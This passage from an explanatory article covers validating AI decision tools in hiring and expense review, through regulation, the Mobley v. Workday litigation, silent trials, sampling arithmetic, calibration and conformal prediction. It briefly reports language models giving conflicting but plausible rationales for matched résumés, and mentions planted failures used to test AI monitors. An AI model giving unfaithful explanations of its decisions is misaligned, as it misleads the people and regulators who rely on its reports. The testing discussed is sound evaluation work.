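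Article 14 identifies the problem that the experiments on reviewers measured, but it does not show that being aware of the problem solves it. The warning that Li and colleagues tested also made people reject more correct advice. A vendor could meet the requirement with an on-screen warning and have no evidence that its users catch more errors.

Employers don't have to meet the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to that date for AI used in employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the National Law Review reported that month. The GDPR and the two rulings apply in the meantime.

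### Whether a duty to explain rewards good wording

Critics of explanation duties can point out that a regulator who reads a rejection letter can judge whether it is clear but not whether it is true. Language models easily write clear letters. Karvonen and Marks found conflicting rationales for a matched pair of résumés, and both would probably have passed as meaningful explanations. The duty may even discourage honesty, since an employer that admits to an odd or unlawful factor risks a lawsuit, while one that sends a bland, plausible paragraph usually doesn't.

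An explanation gives the affected person something specific to dispute. An employee told only "likely violation, 94% confident" can do little more than deny it, but one told that a dinner exceeded the per-person limit can say who else was there. Houston's teachers won their procedural argument because they had no way to check their scores. Giving a false reason also carries some risk for the employer under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, because a court can compare that reason with the procedure the company actually used.

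The right to an explanation works well against mistakes of fact, because the person affected often knows the facts better than the company does. It works less well when the tool has weighed the facts unfairly, because detecting that requires comparing many applicants. A regulator or a court can demand the data to do this, but an individual rarely has it. The right therefore helps people contest decisions, but an employer can't treat a lack of challenges to its explanations as evidence that its tool is accurate.

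### New York City counts selections

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, does require data on many applicants. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion must get an independent "bias audit" every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them:

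impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark. The calculation does not include the tool's stated confidence, its rationales, or any measure of whether it chose the right people.

The invented tool that shortlisted equal numbers of men and women would have a perfect impact ratio of 1, although it rejected far more of the capable women than of the capable men. The error-free tool in the same example would have a ratio of only 0.5. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate a tool, but a high ratio doesn't show that the tool is valid or that it makes equally few mistakes about each group.

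The city has also done little to find out who complies. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department in charge, which had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about such tools to the city's information line, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but employers have little reason to fear them if nobody checks whether they comply.

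Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. An employer presumably can't escape liability by showing that an AI tool recommended a rejection, however high its stated confidence or however good its reasons sounded. The law makes the employer responsible but doesn't specify what evidence would show that a tool is sound. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, go further by making the quality, scope and results of an employer's anti-bias testing relevant to a claim or defence.

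### Mobley v. Workday

All these rules depend on someone being able to establish which applicants a tool assessed. That is now in dispute in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California against a company whose software employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's screening tools, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. He alleges that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

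In May 2025 the court allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action on a preliminary basis. Mobley had alleged that they were all affected by a single policy of using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) said the critical issue was whether that system has a disparate impact on people over 40. It also noted that Workday could later try to show that the applicants' situations were too different for a joint case.

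The claims have survived several challenges since then. In June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, refused to dismiss claims under California law, and in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allows disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Justice Department's opinion concerned a different statute, Title VII. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

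Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two documents Workday filed on 10 November 2026. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination claims, saying the classes would cover millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the court to break up the age discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Members must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by the AI features, and Workday argues that "there is no evidence" of this for the overwhelming majority. Its customers choose whether to switch on each feature, and Workday says their recruiters make the decisions.

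Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This supports its point that a rejection doesn't prove the software scored anyone, but it is much weaker evidence that the software had no effect. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected anyway, and a tool could raise the rejection rate for older people without producing any new kind of outcome. Testing for that would require rejection rates by age, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. It also says their expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation.

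These are one side's arguments, and the court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The filings don't show whether the software scored any particular applicant. An applicant has only the rejection email, so to find out, the parties would need each employer's records of which features were turned on, which applications the software processed and what results it returned.

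## How an organisation can test a system before giving it authority

An employer can learn how a tool handles applications before it affects anyone by running a local validation study, which tests the system on the employer's own cases in the set-up the employer plans to use. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the parties are trying to work out years later what a tool did with each application.

### Fixing the question and running silently

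The employer first writes down the decision the system might take over, such as rejecting an expense claim without review. It also keeps the model version, prompt, policy documents, cut-off and screen layout fixed. Roy and colleagues treat readiness as dependent on that whole configuration and advise hiring teams to run small pilot studies on their own job profiles.

The employer should also decide in advance what result would justify giving the system authority. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested rules for letting an AI system's diagnoses skip a doctor's review. When they used their test cases to find the threshold that let through the most diagnoses, the system met its accuracy target much less often on new cases.

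The system then runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people deciding them. Hospitals call this a silent trial, and *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 such trials in 16 countries. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, on live cases. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

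Meanwhile, reviewers who can't see the tool's output judge a random sample of the same cases. The sample should mix flagged and unflagged files, because reviewers who know that the tool flagged every file will expect to find violations. Two people should judge each file separately and then settle their disagreements. They also need facts that aren't in the file, such as who was at the dinner, so someone has to ask.

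Reviewers' mistakes distort the results, because the system looks overconfident when they mark a correct answer wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues found errors in their answer key for a trivia quiz (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). Correcting them and dropping one disputed question raised one model's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%.

### Looking at the cases nobody flagged

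An organisation can recover some of the missing outcomes by following up a random sample of unflagged or rejected cases. Sardine, a vendor of fraud-prevention software, describes a narrower check called "below-the-line testing", which samples cases just under the cut-off. This can show that the cut-off is too high, but it can't reveal violations that the tool scored near zero.

In hiring, the equivalent is to interview some rejected applicants. Suppose a firm rejects 900 people and interviews a random 45 of them, of whom 9 meet its standard. That suggests about 180 of the 900 were suitable, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 300. A good interview doesn't prove that someone would do the job well, so the firm would learn more by hiring a few of them.

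### How many cases are enough

If a system is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of finding no errors in 59 random cases is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An organisation that finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. For any tolerable error rate e, the number of error-free cases it needs is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e), rounded up

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
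|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A good system can also fail a small test. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 59 cases. It would have a better chance of passing a larger test that allows a few errors.

Each combination of confidence band and group needs its own sample. With three bands and four groups, ruling out a 5% error rate in all 12 combinations takes at least 12 × 59 = 708 cases, and ruling out 1% takes 3,588. Some groups will never be large enough. If a tool makes no errors on the only 30 cases from a small office, its error rate there could still be as high as 9.5%.

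*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that testing many groups also creates more chances of a false pass. If the true error rate were 5% in all twelve combinations, at least one would pass by luck about 46% of the time. Keeping that chance below 5% requires 107 error-free cases in each combination instead of 59.

### From 2,000 alerts to a decision

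Suppose a company runs an expense tool silently for three months. The tool checks 40,000 claims and raises 2,000 alerts. Reviewers judge a random sample from each confidence band and from the claims without an alert.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Checked | Violations found | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more (average 95%) | 600 | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| 70–89% (average 80%) | 800 | 150 | 90 | 60% |
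| Below 70% (average 60%) | 600 | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| No alert | 38,000 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |

Applying each share to its whole band gives 552 + 480 + 180 = 1,212 real violations, so about 61% of the alerts are right. The two violations found among the unflagged claims suggest the tool missed about 190, but the true number could plausibly be from 20 to 700. The tool therefore catches between 63% and 98% of violations. Narrowing that range would require checking many more unflagged claims.

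The company wants to know whether the tool could reject claims in the top band by itself. Since 92% comes from a sample, it should use a cautious estimate. Qiu and colleagues use the Wilson lower bound, which for a share p in a sample of n is

lower bound = (p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.645 for 95% confidence, the lower bound for 184 out of 200 is 88%. At the costs used earlier, automatic rejection is worthwhile only above about 99%, so the top band falls well short.

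The average also hides a difference between groups. Suppose 40 of the 200 top-band claims came from staff who travel constantly, and 30 of those alerts were right (75%), compared with 154 of the other 160 (96%). Automatic rejection would be worst for the staff who submit the most claims.

An analyst should therefore review all 2,000 alerts, starting with the top band. This includes the bottom band because 30% is above the 10% at which review becomes worthwhile. The company can pay the unflagged claims without review, apart from a continuing random check.

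The tool could have more authority over a milder step, such as holding a claim until the employee supplies a guest list. If a mistaken hold is a quarter as bad as a miss, and a review is still a tenth as bad as a miss, an automatic hold is best when its chance of being correct is above 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 60%. In the top confidence band, the lower bound on that chance is 62% for the constant travellers and 93% for everyone else, so the tool could place these holds by itself.

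### Correcting the confidence figure

The company can use the same sample to recalibrate the tool, replacing average confidence figures of 95%, 80% and 60% with 92%, 60% and 30%. The company should fit the correction on one part of the sample and check it on the rest. With a single correction for all claims, an analyst would still see 92% for a frequent traveller's claim when the right figure is nearer 75%.

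A correction also applies only to the prompt that produced the confidence figures. When Meyer and colleagues kept two models' answers fixed and reworded the question about confidence, the stated confidence for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold.

### Asking several times

An organisation can instead run the same case several times and use the share of runs that agree as its measure of confidence. The evidence for this method is mixed. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared agreement across ten answers with stated confidence in small open models. Agreement had a Brier score of 0.147, against 0.171 for stated confidence (lower is better), and did about twice as well on the part of the score that measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence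 had the lower calibration error, but mainly because it stayed close to the average success rate.

Meyer and colleagues found the reverse with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Stated confidence had AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three further answers had AUCs of 0.765 and 0.790. All three further answers repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. The studies used different models and numbers of runs, and Meyer's had very few errors to analyse, so neither shows which signal a buyer should prefer.

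Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a particularly poor guide to accuracy when the model is consistently wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues show which errors repetition can fix. Their system misdiagnosed a patient with an inflamed gallbladder in one run and got the diagnosis right in the other four. But when the researchers removed the scans from liver cancer records, it misdiagnosed some patients in run after run. Likewise, if an employee forgot to list two clients, the system will read the same incomplete guest list in every run.

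Repetition also multiplies the computing required. A method in the same study that needs less computing hid the proposed diagnosis and reasoning, then asked the model whether the evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis. On common emergencies, 98.9% of diagnoses were right in the half of cases with the highest scores, the same as with five runs. This method did not flag the first gallbladder diagnosis, because the evidence was sufficient but the model had misread it. A company can use the silent run to compare all these signals on its own files, since the reviewers have already established the right answers.

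### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses checked cases to turn a model's scores into a set of possible answers. For each checked file, the company records a measure of the tool's error, such as one minus the probability it assigned to the right answer. With 99 files and a target of 90%, the company takes the 90th smallest value. If that is 0.70, the set for a new file includes every verdict with a probability of at least 0.30. A file with a 94% probability of violation gets a single verdict, while one at 60% gets both "violation" and "no violation" and goes to a person.

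The set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, however poor the model's probabilities are, provided that new files come from the same mix as the checked ones. But when a set contains only one verdict, that verdict can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose 500 of 1,000 files get both verdicts, so their sets must contain the right answer, and 100 of the other 500 get the wrong single verdict. The sets contain the right answer for 90% of the files, but 20% of the single verdicts are wrong.

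The guarantee also holds only on average across people. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a 90% target produced sets that were right for about 94% of women and 86% of men. They were right for 99% of people aged 18 to 39 but only 82% of those over 60. Calibrating each group separately brought them all to 90%, but raised the share of the oldest group sent to a doctor from 59% to 71%.

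Calibrating separately for each group requires enough checked cases in each one. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), on predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease, could not repair the guarantee for its rarest groups, which had fewer than 20 cases. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) states that, as with calibration, an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without strong assumptions.

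Even the average guarantee can fail when conditions change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage fell from a guaranteed 90% to 74% when the models faced unanimous support for a wrong answer, which the calibration cases had not included.

### Testing the reasons and the reviewers

The company can check whether the tool uses facts it should ignore by changing one fact at a time, as in the résumé studies. If it changes only the employee's name or office in 299 files and no verdict changes, it can be 95% confident that the change affects fewer than 1% of verdicts on such files. To test a stated reason, it can remove the cited fact and see whether the verdict changes more often than when it removes an irrelevant detail.

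An employer can build similar tests for hiring from its own job descriptions by adding and removing qualifications. Castleman and colleagues designed their method so that auditors could rerun it with new postings, which the model can't have seen in training. They checked 80 of their generated pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors, so an employer should read a sample of its test résumés too.

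Citations need a random check too. If someone checks 59 randomly chosen citations and finds that every source supports the claim it is cited for, it is likely that fewer than 5% of all the system's citations don't support their claims.

A silent run can't show how people will respond to the tool, which is why *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) says that a successful silent run doesn't by itself justify putting a system into use. The company also needs to test the reviewers. It can plant known errors in their ordinary queue, such as a false flag with a convincing rationale or a clearance for a claim that breaks the policy. Reviewers should know that some files are tests, but not which ones. The company can use invented employees or closed cases so that a planted error doesn't harm anyone.

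If reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted false flags, or 70%, they would still miss about 14 of the roughly 48 false alerts in the top band every three months. The test should also include correct recommendations, because reviewers could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, which the company can find in the results of the silent run.

Such tests seem to be rare. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that outside testers have planted failures to test the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors pass on. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and tests of real reviewers, which take far more resources.

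### Moving up and down the ladder

| Rung | What the study should show first |
|---|---|
| Background information | The tool works on the organisation's own files and cites real sources |
| Ordering a queue | Cases it ranks higher contain more violations, or better candidates |
| Reviewed recommendation | Reviewers catch most planted errors and decide more accurately with the tool than without it |
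| Decision by default | The lower bound on accuracy clears the cost threshold in every group, and the people who can object do so when they should |
| Decision without review | The lower bound clears the threshold with no help from reviewers |

A group too small to test should stay at the third rung or below, even if the tool has more authority over everyone else.

The protocol that Qiu and colleagues tested works in a similar way. The system could accept half its diagnoses without review only if the lower bound on their accuracy reached 95%. If one run wasn't good enough, the protocol called for five, and if five weren't enough, a doctor reviewed every case. Common emergencies almost always passed with one run, while abdominal pain usually needed five. A set of cases from many specialties never passed, even with a target of 90%.

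Their study also shows that a few hundred cases can be too few for a strict target. With 300 local cases, raising the target from 95% to 98% sent every case back to doctors in more than 85% of simulated trials. Half of the 300 cases gives only 150 accepted diagnoses, which is too few to confirm the 98% target if even one is wrong.

When an organisation grants a system authority, it should write down which changes will reduce that authority. A new model version is an obvious one, and Roy and colleagues add changes to the prompt, the output format, the screening rules and the permissions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also lists changes to the documents a model draws on, such as a revised travel policy. After any of these changes, the system should go back to making recommendations that people review until it passes testing again. Rerunning a stored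 set of checked files gives a quick first indication of what has changed.

Changes in the people being assessed are harder to notice because the software stays the same. A hiring tool tested on experienced applicants may start receiving many applications from recent graduates, or a company that uses a tool to check expenses may open an office in a city where dinners cost more. A sudden change in the share of cases the tool flags is a warning sign. Reviewing a random sample of cases each month can catch problems that don't affect this share.

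### The cost, and the human standard

In the worked example, two reviewers each judge 900 files, which takes 300 hours at ten minutes a file. If the tool took over the 600 top-band alerts, it would save about 100 hours every three months, so the firm would recover the time spent on the study in nine months. A firm with only 200 alerts a year may never have enough cases to justify automatic sanctions, but it can still use the tool to decide which alerts to review first. The Federal Reserve guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete in urgent cases, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

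In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of banks, argues that too much testing does harm because overlapping reviews delay new models by months while criminals adapt. It says an imperfect model may be worth running if it finds crime that the bank would otherwise miss. It also calls running old and new systems in parallel an artefact of less advanced testing, and prefers to test on historical data and have experts rate a sample of alerts.

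This argument is reasonable for a tool that only suggests cases to investigate, since an investigator can discard a bad lead, but it is weaker for sanctions. Historical records also contain few outcomes for cases that nobody investigated.

Another objection is that organisations seldom test their human decision-makers this way. If a company demands 99% accuracy from a tool but never measures its analysts, it may keep the worse process. It can avoid this by measuring both on the same cases during a silent run, while people are still making the decisions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a silent run in which a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while an agency distributed rental assistance as usual. Within a year, 22 of them had used homelessness services, and the model would have directed help to 17 people whom the existing process missed. A fair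 comparison must also count the people whom the existing process would help and the model would miss.

Suppose reviewers establish the right answer for 400 random sanctions-screening matches. The tool is wrong on 60 and the analysts are wrong on 80, with 40 matches that both get wrong. The comparison depends on the matches that only one of them gets wrong, which number 20 for the tool and 40 for the analysts. If both were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Analysts who review the tool's output may still miss many of its mistakes, since they were also wrong on 40 of the 60 matches it got wrong.

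The company should also compare the kinds of error each process makes, because a process with fewer mistakes overall could still wrongly block more customers. The earlier cost threshold applies to people too, so if analysts turn out to be right about only 85% of the employees they sanction, their decisions need a second review.
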